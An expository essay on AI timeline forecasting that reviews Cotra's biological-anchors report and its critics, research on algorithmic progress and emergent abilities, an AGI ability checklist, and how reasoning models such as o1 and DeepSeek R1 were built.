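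### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as "biological anchors". Its forecast centres on when somebody could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Being able to afford that compute is a prerequisite for transformative AI and may come some years before it.

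Nobody knew how much compute that was, so Cotra used six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity. Epoch AI explains most of them in plain language.

| Anchor | Compute needed to train transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a human brain performs while growing up, from birth to the age of 32 |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons |
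| Neural network (three versions) | As much as a network with the brain's processing power would need according to trends in machine learning, if feedback on its actions arrives after a short, medium or long time |
| Genome | As much as it would take to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 10²⁴ in 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times as many, but no change on the scale of the industrial revolution followed. Cotra had not expected one at that level, because she thought machines would learn less efficiently than children. She put the median requirement under this anchor at about 10²⁸ operations in 2020.

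Cotra gave the most weight to the neural-network anchors. These require converting computing power per second into a model size, and *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the steps. Cotra assumed the machine would run at 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times the brain's rate. At about 10 operations per parameter, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with GPT-3's 10¹¹. From past machine-learning projects, she estimated that training it would take about *H* × 10³⁰ operations, where *H* is the "horizon", the number of seconds before the system can tell whether an action helped. The horizon is about one second for a slot machine and could be ten years for founding a company. With a horizon of about a day, training would take roughly 10³⁵ operations, 10¹² times as many as GPT-3 took.

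The date then depends on how fast developers close the gap. They can do so by buying more compute or by finding algorithms that use it better, and forecasters multiply the two to get "effective compute". If the requirement is *R*, the starting level is *S* and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

log(*R*/*S*) / log *g*.

For a gap of 10¹², the wait is almost 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years if it is 10.7 times a year. A tenfold error in *R* moves the date by only about two years in the first case and one in the second. Cotra's more elaborate model used a range of requirements and assumed that spending would eventually slow, and its median date was about 2050.

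Two years later she brought the median forward to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She had lowered her threshold because she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough to set off the rest. She had also found an error in her estimate of computing prices, which anyone could have checked. In 2020 a dollar bought nearly ten times as much effective computation as she had assumed.

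### What the retrospectives found

Alexander revisited the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and judged that its premises had held up much better than its predicted date. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, as Cotra had expected, and her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200 per cent. Developers also made training runs longer, which she had not modelled. Together, these changes meant that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, instead of the 3.6-fold that she and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected.

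Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lowered this rate, partly because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have raised it. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, than on the hard ones at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, and Alexander agrees. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo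 Research argued that the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single value instead of a range that could change over time.

Alexander concludes that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the forecast look prescient. His evidence, a 2025 update of Davidson's model by John Crox, only partly supports this. The update moved the date for AI that can do all economic work from 2040 to about 2030, but the new growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ effective operations to about 2 × 10³². Crox based the lower figure on a guess that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks.

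### Whether the brain fixes the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one will need from how much the other used. The amount of computing needed for human-level AI falls as its builders learn more. On this view, a brain's worth of computing is not sufficient without the brain's design, which nobody has, and it is not a prerequisite, because someone with a better design could manage with less.

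Chess shows how far a requirement can move. Twelve years after Deep Blue's victory, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires while playing at grandmaster level. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Anyone who had assumed that Deep Blue's speed was required for grandmaster chess would have been wrong by a factor of 10,000, even though they would have based that estimate on a machine that already played chess.

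Cotra's defenders can reply that she never treated the brain's computing as a strict minimum. Her requirement falls over time as algorithms improve, and her argument can be read as giving a latest date, so it still works if somebody finds a cheaper route. If a scaled-up version of known methods would work, the outcome becomes affordable no later than that version does. Cotra put the probability that it would work at about 80 per cent. The argument requires only that the brain indicate roughly how large a network would have to be. Alexander adds that the strangest anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He also notes that Yudkowsky expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and he sees no such change up to early 2026.

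*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, rejects the argument that the errors cancel out. It gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and an alien landing at the other. A minister told that the two cancel out would still doubt everything in between. The evolution anchor raises the same doubt, because more than 90 per cent of it is computation by nematode worms. Multiplying rough guesses does work when each guess is only slightly off. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But the estimator must understand each factor, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody understood the main one. The reply also counts letting models reason for longer before they answer as the kind of change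 Yudkowsky had in mind.

It then prematurely declares that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the years since 2020 have tested her growth rates but not her threshold. Those rates were too low, which is a good reason to expect an earlier date than hers if compute is what matters. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because someone would find something better, and events so far fit the first possibility. They provide little evidence about whether 10³⁰ operations, or 10³⁵, is anywhere near the right number.

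Newer forecasting models mostly no longer derive the threshold from biology. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated a model that sets the required compute from the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Forecasters can compare this threshold with each new AI system, which they could not do with the threshold based on nematodes. They still have to judge how long a task a system must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

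### Techniques that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important techniques for improving efficiency save little compute for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Gains in efficiency therefore depend partly on growth in compute. Forecasters who multiply the two usually treat them as separate, as if the benefits of a technique were available to everyone from the day it was published.

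They began with an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they trained a small Transformer, the type of model behind current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, made a model 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for techniques they had not tested still gave a total gain of less than 100 times.

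They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how fast each improved. Suppose a model's prediction error, minus the minimum any model can reach, is *A*/*C*ᵐ for the old design and *B*/*C*ⁿ for the new one, where *C* is training compute and *A*, *B*, *m* and *n* are constants. If *m* and *n* are equal, the new design reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size. If *n* is larger, that factor grows in proportion to the old design's compute raised to the power 1 − *m*/*n*, without limit as long as both formulas hold.

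Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between LSTMs and Transformers. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gave a saving of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, and 352 times at those of 2023. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The gain from this "Chinchilla" rule, named after their model, also depended on scale and reached a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All other improvements contributed a factor of about 2.6, bringing the total to roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into shares that add up, the two gains that depended on scale made up 88 per cent of the total.

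The numbers for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, whereas leading models had hundreds of billions, so a small error in the slopes would change the result considerably. The team also admits that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and that it did not test improvements in data, which may explain part of the remaining factor of 6.5 between its total and Ho's. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with size is better supported, because it appears within the range the team tested.

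If the benefit of better training methods depends on scale, "efficient training methods exist" is an incomplete entry on a forecaster's list. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they credit to ten years of hardware improvement. A university group with one graphics card and a company with a data centre could read the same paper in 2017, but the company got most of the benefit. The entry needs to state the scale at which the method gives a large benefit and whether anyone who might attempt the outcome can afford to work at that scale.

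The measured rate of progress also depends on which model new ones are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger Transformers with one further refinement, "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Although the company is only buying more compute, its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they are always twice as efficient and so show no improvement over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three prominent estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. A forecaster who uses such a rate should check whether it would continue if spending on compute levelled off.

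### The compute needed to find an improvement

Developers also need compute to discover new methods. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI by restricting researchers' access to chips. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips.

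The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 used three years later. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. These were mostly ways of doing the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many processors, required hardware about 600 times as fast as the Transformer team's.

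Barnett then found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a cap of eight H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of 2023. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5 times a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If this continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3.

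His totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, later tests of whether a method still works in larger models, and everything that companies keep secret. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so some innovations might still have been made under a cap lower than the amount their inventors used.

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a member of a University of Chicago team, looks instead at the size of the gains. The team reviewed the literature, ran small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This seems to contradict Barnett's low compute figure for the Transformer, but he counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Its inventors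 could build one with little compute, but somebody had to train much larger ones to learn that its advantage over the LSTM would keep growing. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method could even make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers without enough compute would then discard it. Under a strict compute cap, the Transformer might have remained one promising design among many for years.

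### A checklist of human abilities

None of these quantities measures what an AI system can do, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) checked abilities directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built by giving people many different tests and finding which results rise and fall together. They took ten broad abilities from it, leaving out physical ones such as touch and movement, and made each worth up to 10 points. A system that scores 100 is an AGI by this definition.

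| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas, and GPT-5 scored above zero in three of them. Both models scored zero in the fourth, storing new memories, which covers abilities such as remembering the gist of a story from an earlier session or keeping to a user's correction later without a reminder. The retrieval score did not improve either, partly because it includes avoiding "hallucinations", the false statements that a model produces as if it remembered them.

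The total is less informative than the separate scores. Brett Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage gets 9 points from the pair, but he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can retain nothing new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticises averaging because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. The choice of average can change the verdict. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero, because one of the scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the definition as a test that a system must pass in every ability, and the models of 2025 do not pass it.

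The checklist gives prerequisites of AGI only because its authors defined AGI that way. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. An assistant that saves notes and looks them up may do a job that a person would do from memory. Reynolds regards such aids as a way of faking persistence, which is right if the question is whether the system has a human-like memory. But the notes could be an adequate substitute for the purpose of doing the job, in which case a zero for memory would not rule out automation. Test results can also depend on how much help the system gets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to show an ability when prompted.

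The scores also go out of date, because Hendrycks and colleagues described tasks for people to try by hand and did not publish an automatic test that would produce a new total with every release. Later work still uses the original scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, takes its AI scores from Hendrycks and colleagues' table, although developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5. A forecaster in late 2026 can record that GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing new memories in October 2025, but would have to run the tasks on current models before calling the condition unmet.

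## Judging whether the last condition will bring a jump: the case of reasoning models

When only one condition on a list is unmet, the forecaster has to judge how much meeting it will change. It will make little difference if the outcome improves a little with every condition, but an outcome can also stay out of reach until the last condition is met and then arrive quickly. Something close to this happened with reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and it was far better at mathematics than the company's earlier models. Most of its ingredients had been public for a year or more.

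### How partial progress stays hidden

Suppose a task requires five abilities. A system with four of them scores no better than one with none, so a forecaster who looks only at results on the task sees no progress until a system has all five.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, put this idea into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a system learns a given ability in one step of training. The chance that it still lacks the ability after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, so the chance that it has learned it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If a task combines *n* abilities, and the system learns them independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has them all by step *t* is

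(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01, the formula gives these results:

| Step | Chance of having one given ability | Chance of having all five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

By step 100 the system has learned, on average, more than three of the five abilities, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of being able to do the task.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps needed for the chance to reach some level *P*. This is log(1 − *r*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole number, where *r* is the *n*th root of *P*. The chance reaches 50% after 69 steps for one ability, 204 for five and 427 for fifty. Going from five abilities to fifty therefore only about doubles the number of steps.

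Okawa and colleagues say that learning is much sharper when a task combines more abilities. This is true if the rise is measured by the proportional increase in training, but not if it is measured in steps. The chance of having one ability rises from 10 to 90 per cent between about steps 10 and 229, a more than twentyfold increase in training. The chance of having all five stays flat for longer, then makes the same rise between about steps 99 and 385, which takes more steps but less than a fourfold increase in training. Charts of AI progress usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, which makes the second rise look much steeper.

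On its own, the model predicts a delay followed by a fairly quick rise. A jump happens only if the other abilities are already in place and the last one arrives fast. If a system certainly has four of the five, its chance of doing the task equals its chance of having the fifth, and rises at the same rate. A forecaster should therefore check how securely the other conditions are met and how quickly the last one could be met. Multiplying the chances is also valid only if the abilities are independent, and real conditions often are not.

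The idea came from an experiment with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Okawa and colleagues trained them on simple pictures of a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training pictures covered only four of the eight possible combinations, and the team then tested the models on the others. By about the twentieth pass through the data, a model could draw combinations that differed in one feature from something it had seen. At around the fortieth pass, it suddenly learned to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two. Colour was the limiting factor, because the model had learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass but kept drawing in red, the most common colour in its training data.

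In another version, the team chose training pictures that often differed in several features at once. The model then drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not correct this. The model therefore needed not only examples of every shape, colour and size, but also to learn that these features were separate. A test on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the order of learning. The team warns against applying its results directly to large models.

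### Abilities that depend on a shared structure

Several abilities can also improve together because they share a prerequisite. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on an invented language with two sets of rules. A grammar fixed the order of the parts of speech, and "type constraints" fixed which properties a thing could have, so that a man could be tall or walk but a telephone could not. Once the models had trained on enough data to learn the grammar and the constraints, their scores on several small tasks rose suddenly and at about the same time.

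The team compares this to percolation, in which scattered links join up into a large network. Here, each link connects a thing to a property that the model has seen it paired with. At first the links form many small clusters. As links are added, the clusters merge, and at a fairly definite point a large share of them join into one. Chains of shared properties then connect things and properties that the model has never seen together, which gives it a basis for guessing which new pairs are allowed.

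In the simplest case, with *E* things, *K* properties and lines placed at random, this point comes at about √(*EK*) lines, a standard result in the theory of random networks. With 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, that is about 2,000 of the 4 million possible lines. With four times as many properties, it is about 4,000 lines. Lubana and colleagues found that a percolation model could predict how the point of sudden improvement moved when they changed the structure of their data.

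They would call an ability "emergent" only if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the model learns some underlying structure at the same time. Researchers who identified that structure could test for it directly, and so learn when a separate training run was about to improve. They knew what to look for in the invented language because they had put the structure there, but they would have to guess with a large language model.

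### Jumps that come from the way people keep score

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparent jumps in language models come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *q*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁵. As *q* rises from 50 to 80 and then 95 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 33 and then 77 per cent. A researcher who gives credit for each correct digit sees only the steady rise in *q*.

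This is the same arithmetic as in the Okawa team's model, and it raises a doubt about the picture experiment. The jump appeared when the team multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size, but a measure that added them rose smoothly. Okawa and colleagues think the smooth measure is the misleading one. A small red triangle doesn't meet a request for a small blue one, even though its shape and size are right.

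Lubana and colleagues add that a smooth measure can give misleading scores. One measure that Schaeffer's team used averages the distance between each digit of an answer and the correct digit. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score, though 22 is much closer. Lubana and colleagues also cite experiments in which smooth measures jumped, so the choice of measure cannot explain every jump.

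The objection is right about many charts, but it matters less for forecasts of usefulness, because a system's reliability can improve smoothly while the number of tasks it can finish jumps. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger eggsyntax (2024), reports an argument of this kind from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. A system that fails at 5 per cent of steps will complete a 15-step task only 46 per cent of the time, while one that fails at 1 per cent will complete it 86 per cent of the time. An employer cares about the finished task, but a forecaster can get an earlier warning by measuring the failure rate for each step.

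### The ingredients of a reasoning model

The ingredients of reasoning models appeared over several years. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that large language models solve more mathematical problems if the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that on mathematics and reasoning the technique could be equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute.

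Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a way to train a model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers. Its developers keep the attempts that reached the right answer, train the model on them and repeat the process. Other groups used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. But models trained with these older methods stopped improving after a few rounds, according to *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025).

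Developers also needed verifiers, which check whether an answer or a step toward it is right. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that graded every step of a mathematical solution.

The next ingredient was evidence about inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer a question rather than to learn. In July 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues studied the effect of letting a model attempt each problem many times. In August, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that extra inference compute can help more than a larger model.

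Finally, developers needed a strong base model, a language model trained on text but not yet trained to behave in particular ways. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. GPT-4 was available from 2023. But even in January 2025, when reasoning models already existed, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, wrote that researchers did not really know which traits made a base model suitable. He suspected that the method would fail on older base models whose training data had no examples of instructions and responses.

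He made these remarks in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), the day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI had not published its recipe for o1, so DeepSeek's report was the first good public account of how the ingredients are combined.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3. The training rewarded correct answers in the required format and updated the model thousands of times. Lambert's own group normally used hundreds of updates. R1-Zero's responses grew longer and its results improved, though it sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek then made R1 in four stages:

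1. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, including some from R1-Zero.
2. It ran reinforcement learning at large scale on problems with answers that a program could check.
3. It trained the model on 800,000 selected responses, three quarters of them reasoning and the rest general conversation.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time with a mixture of checkable problems and rewards for responses that people would prefer.

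This recipe used neither a model to grade every step nor an explicit search through a tree of possible solutions, though researchers had worked hard on both. A forecaster who had listed either as a prerequisite would have been wrong. Developers did need some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and for mathematics a program that compared the final answer with the correct one was enough.

OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a 2024 qualifying examination for the American mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each, while its predecessor, GPT-4o, solved 12 per cent. Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 by fitting a curve to the compute and scores of earlier OpenAI models. On a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI's estimate was about nine times as much, although o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more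 compute to train than GPT-4o. Across several tests and models, most estimates of this factor fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. Scott Alexander cites 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, and at that rate the new method brought roughly a year's progress.

Epoch AI's researchers call these estimates highly uncertain. They had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on. The gain also includes the benefit of thinking for longer, which accounted for about half of the total in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

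The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found very little in personal writing and editing. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. This fits the multiplicative model if checkable answers are one of the factors, since the product stays low wherever that factor is close to zero. But checkability doesn't explain why reasoning models also did better on a test of open-ended creative answers.

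### An experiment on one ingredient

Forecasters can rarely rerun history with one condition removed, but Gandhi and colleagues ran a similar test on small models. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

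Both models started out poor at the game. After about 30 steps of training, Qwen began to write much longer responses and its results improved. By step 250 it solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while Llama solved about 30 per cent. To explain the gap, the team looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is not working;
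- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama even before the training. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of them than the small one but still backtracked little, so size alone had not produced that behaviour.

The difference between the models could still have been a coincidence, since Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. To test this, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems that showed the behaviours, and trained Llama briefly on them before the reinforcement learning, a step it calls "priming". It tried backtracking alone, backtracking paired with each of the other behaviours, and all four together. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen had. When Llama was primed with all four behaviours, the reinforcement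 learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

The team tested whether priming helped merely because it taught Llama to write more. They primed it with either empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples. In both cases Llama reached only about 30 to 35 per cent, much as it had without priming. Training on empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours.

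Llama might also have been learning correct solutions from the examples. To test this, the team made a set of examples in which every answer was wrong but the reasoning still showed the four behaviours. Llama did just as well after priming with these as it did after priming with correct answers. It apparently needed to start with the behaviours, and could then learn from the rewards which attempts succeeded.

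All the priming examples came from Countdown, so the team also tried ordinary mathematical text. Verification and backtracking were uncommon in the 200,000 documents it checked from two collections of mathematical web pages. The team then chose one set of documents that showed these behaviours and another that hardly did, both from the same collection, and had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen after further training on the set that showed the behaviours, but improved little after training on the other set.

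Gandhi and colleagues call the behaviours necessary for this kind of self-improvement. Their controls show that the behaviours caused the difference between these models, but not that they are necessary. They tested two small models for 250 steps on one game, and a longer run or another kind of training might have produced the behaviours or made up for their absence. The evidence supports calling them an enabling condition. The condition was also easy to meet, since 8.3 million tokens is a tiny addition to the trillions on which developers train language models. A condition this easy to meet is unlikely to hold back progress for long once somebody has identified it.

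Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found that repeated attempts could replace one of the behaviours, backtracking, in Countdown, at least where a program could pick out a correct answer. They trained very small models, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. Some learned to backtrack from full records of a search, including the dead ends. Others saw only correct solutions and made many separate attempts at each problem. With the same inference compute, the models that backtracked did better at Sudoku but worse at Countdown. The records had taught them to copy an inefficient search, while the other models found shorter routes.

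The result changed when Qin and colleagues added reinforcement learning. The models that could backtrack improved at every level of computing allowed for answering. The others improved on their first attempt but gained less from making many attempts. This supports the main finding of Gandhi's team, that models that already backtrack can gain more from reinforcement learning, even though backtracking is not always the best way to solve the problem.

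### What people could say in mid-2024

In June 2024, three months before o1-preview, a forecaster outside the leading companies could have written this list:

| Condition | State in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Models that can write out useful steps | Met since 2022 |
| A way to check answers automatically | Met for much of mathematics and programming, but not for most writing |
| A strong base model | Probably met by GPT-4 and its rivals |
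| Evidence that longer thinking pays | Clear in board games; the main papers on language models came out in July and August |
| Reinforcement learning that keeps improving a model's reasoning | No public evidence; earlier methods had levelled off |
| People with the means and motive to try | Met |

Reinforcement learning was the limiting condition. The forecaster could reasonably have said from this list that nothing known ruled out reasoning models, and that if somebody got the training to work, results in mathematics and programming would probably rise fast. The forecaster could not have used the list to predict that this would happen in September. The companies had stopped publishing their most important methods, so an outsider could not tell how close they were to getting the training to work.

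Aschenbrenner was among those who made the optimistic half of this argument at the time. In June, he wrote that models mostly still did not "think before they speak". He described a "test-time compute overhang", a large gain available from letting existing models think for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of work, and he expected an enormous jump in ability if models could use them. He also pointed to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. He thought that finding an equivalent of the second step for language models was a key research problem, and he reported rumours that all the leading companies were betting heavily on such methods.

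His forecast identified the missing condition and the likely size of the change, but was less definite about timing. He expected systems that worked more like a colleague than a chatbot by 2027, though he also saw a real chance that progress would stall as developers ran out of text to train on.

Aidan McLaughlin, who had worked on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, made a similar prediction by analogy with chess in *AI Search*, an essay from earlier in 2024. He described how Leela used deep learning to overtake the older program Stockfish in 2019. Leela's team then built larger networks, but Stockfish regained the lead because it was better at searching through possible moves. McLaughlin thought that giving language models "search", meaning the ability to think for longer, might overturn the established relation between a model's size and its performance.

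After o1 appeared, McLaughlin said that it proved his prediction. He was broadly right, since more thinking time did improve results, as the analogy with chess engines had suggested. But the analogy didn't predict the method well, because chess engines explore a tree of moves, whereas the successful reasoning models wrote one long chain of thought in which they could change course. McLaughlin also doubted that reinforcement learning would help with open-ended work such as philosophy, where nobody knows how to reward answers that are better than any human's. Epoch AI's uneven results partly support him.

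François Chollet, who created the ARC test of abstract visual puzzles, was the most prominent sceptic. He argued that language models only appear to reason because they have seen so many similar problems, and that even much larger models would not solve new kinds of problem. Results on ARC supported him at the time. Its puzzles are easy for people and require little knowledge, and *On the Dwarkesh Chollet Podcast and the Cruxes of Scaling* reports his observation that programs which searched for a rule did better on them than language models. Eggsyntax quotes him as saying on that podcast, in June 2024, that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80 per cent on ARC within a year.

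In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. If o3 counts as a language model, the forecast failed in about six months. Chollet had added that how a system reached such a score would also matter. This was fair, because o3 had undergone a kind of training that the models he was criticising lacked. His claim was much stronger against the language models of June 2024 than against the systems developers could build from them.

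The intermediate position also gave too little attention to further training (posttraining), which produced the gain. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, which appeared on 24 June, asked whether larger models or added tools would overcome the failures in reasoning. It gave a 75 per cent chance that language models would keep improving on ARC and on block-rearranging puzzles as they grew, and a 65 per cent chance that the current design, with tools, would become able to do original AI research. It discussed further training only in a footnote. Eggsyntax thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method then used to make chatbots helpful, was unlikely to fix reasoning, and that "posttraining improvements" was too vague a category to assess.

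Eggsyntax did, however, state what evidence would matter. The strongest evidence against general reasoning was that even the largest models failed almost completely at block puzzles once researchers disguised the wording. When o1-preview did much better on the disguised puzzles, eggsyntax added a note telling readers to consider it significantly more likely that language models can reason generally. The original test may have exaggerated the weakness, since some of the disguised puzzles were nearly incomprehensible to people too.

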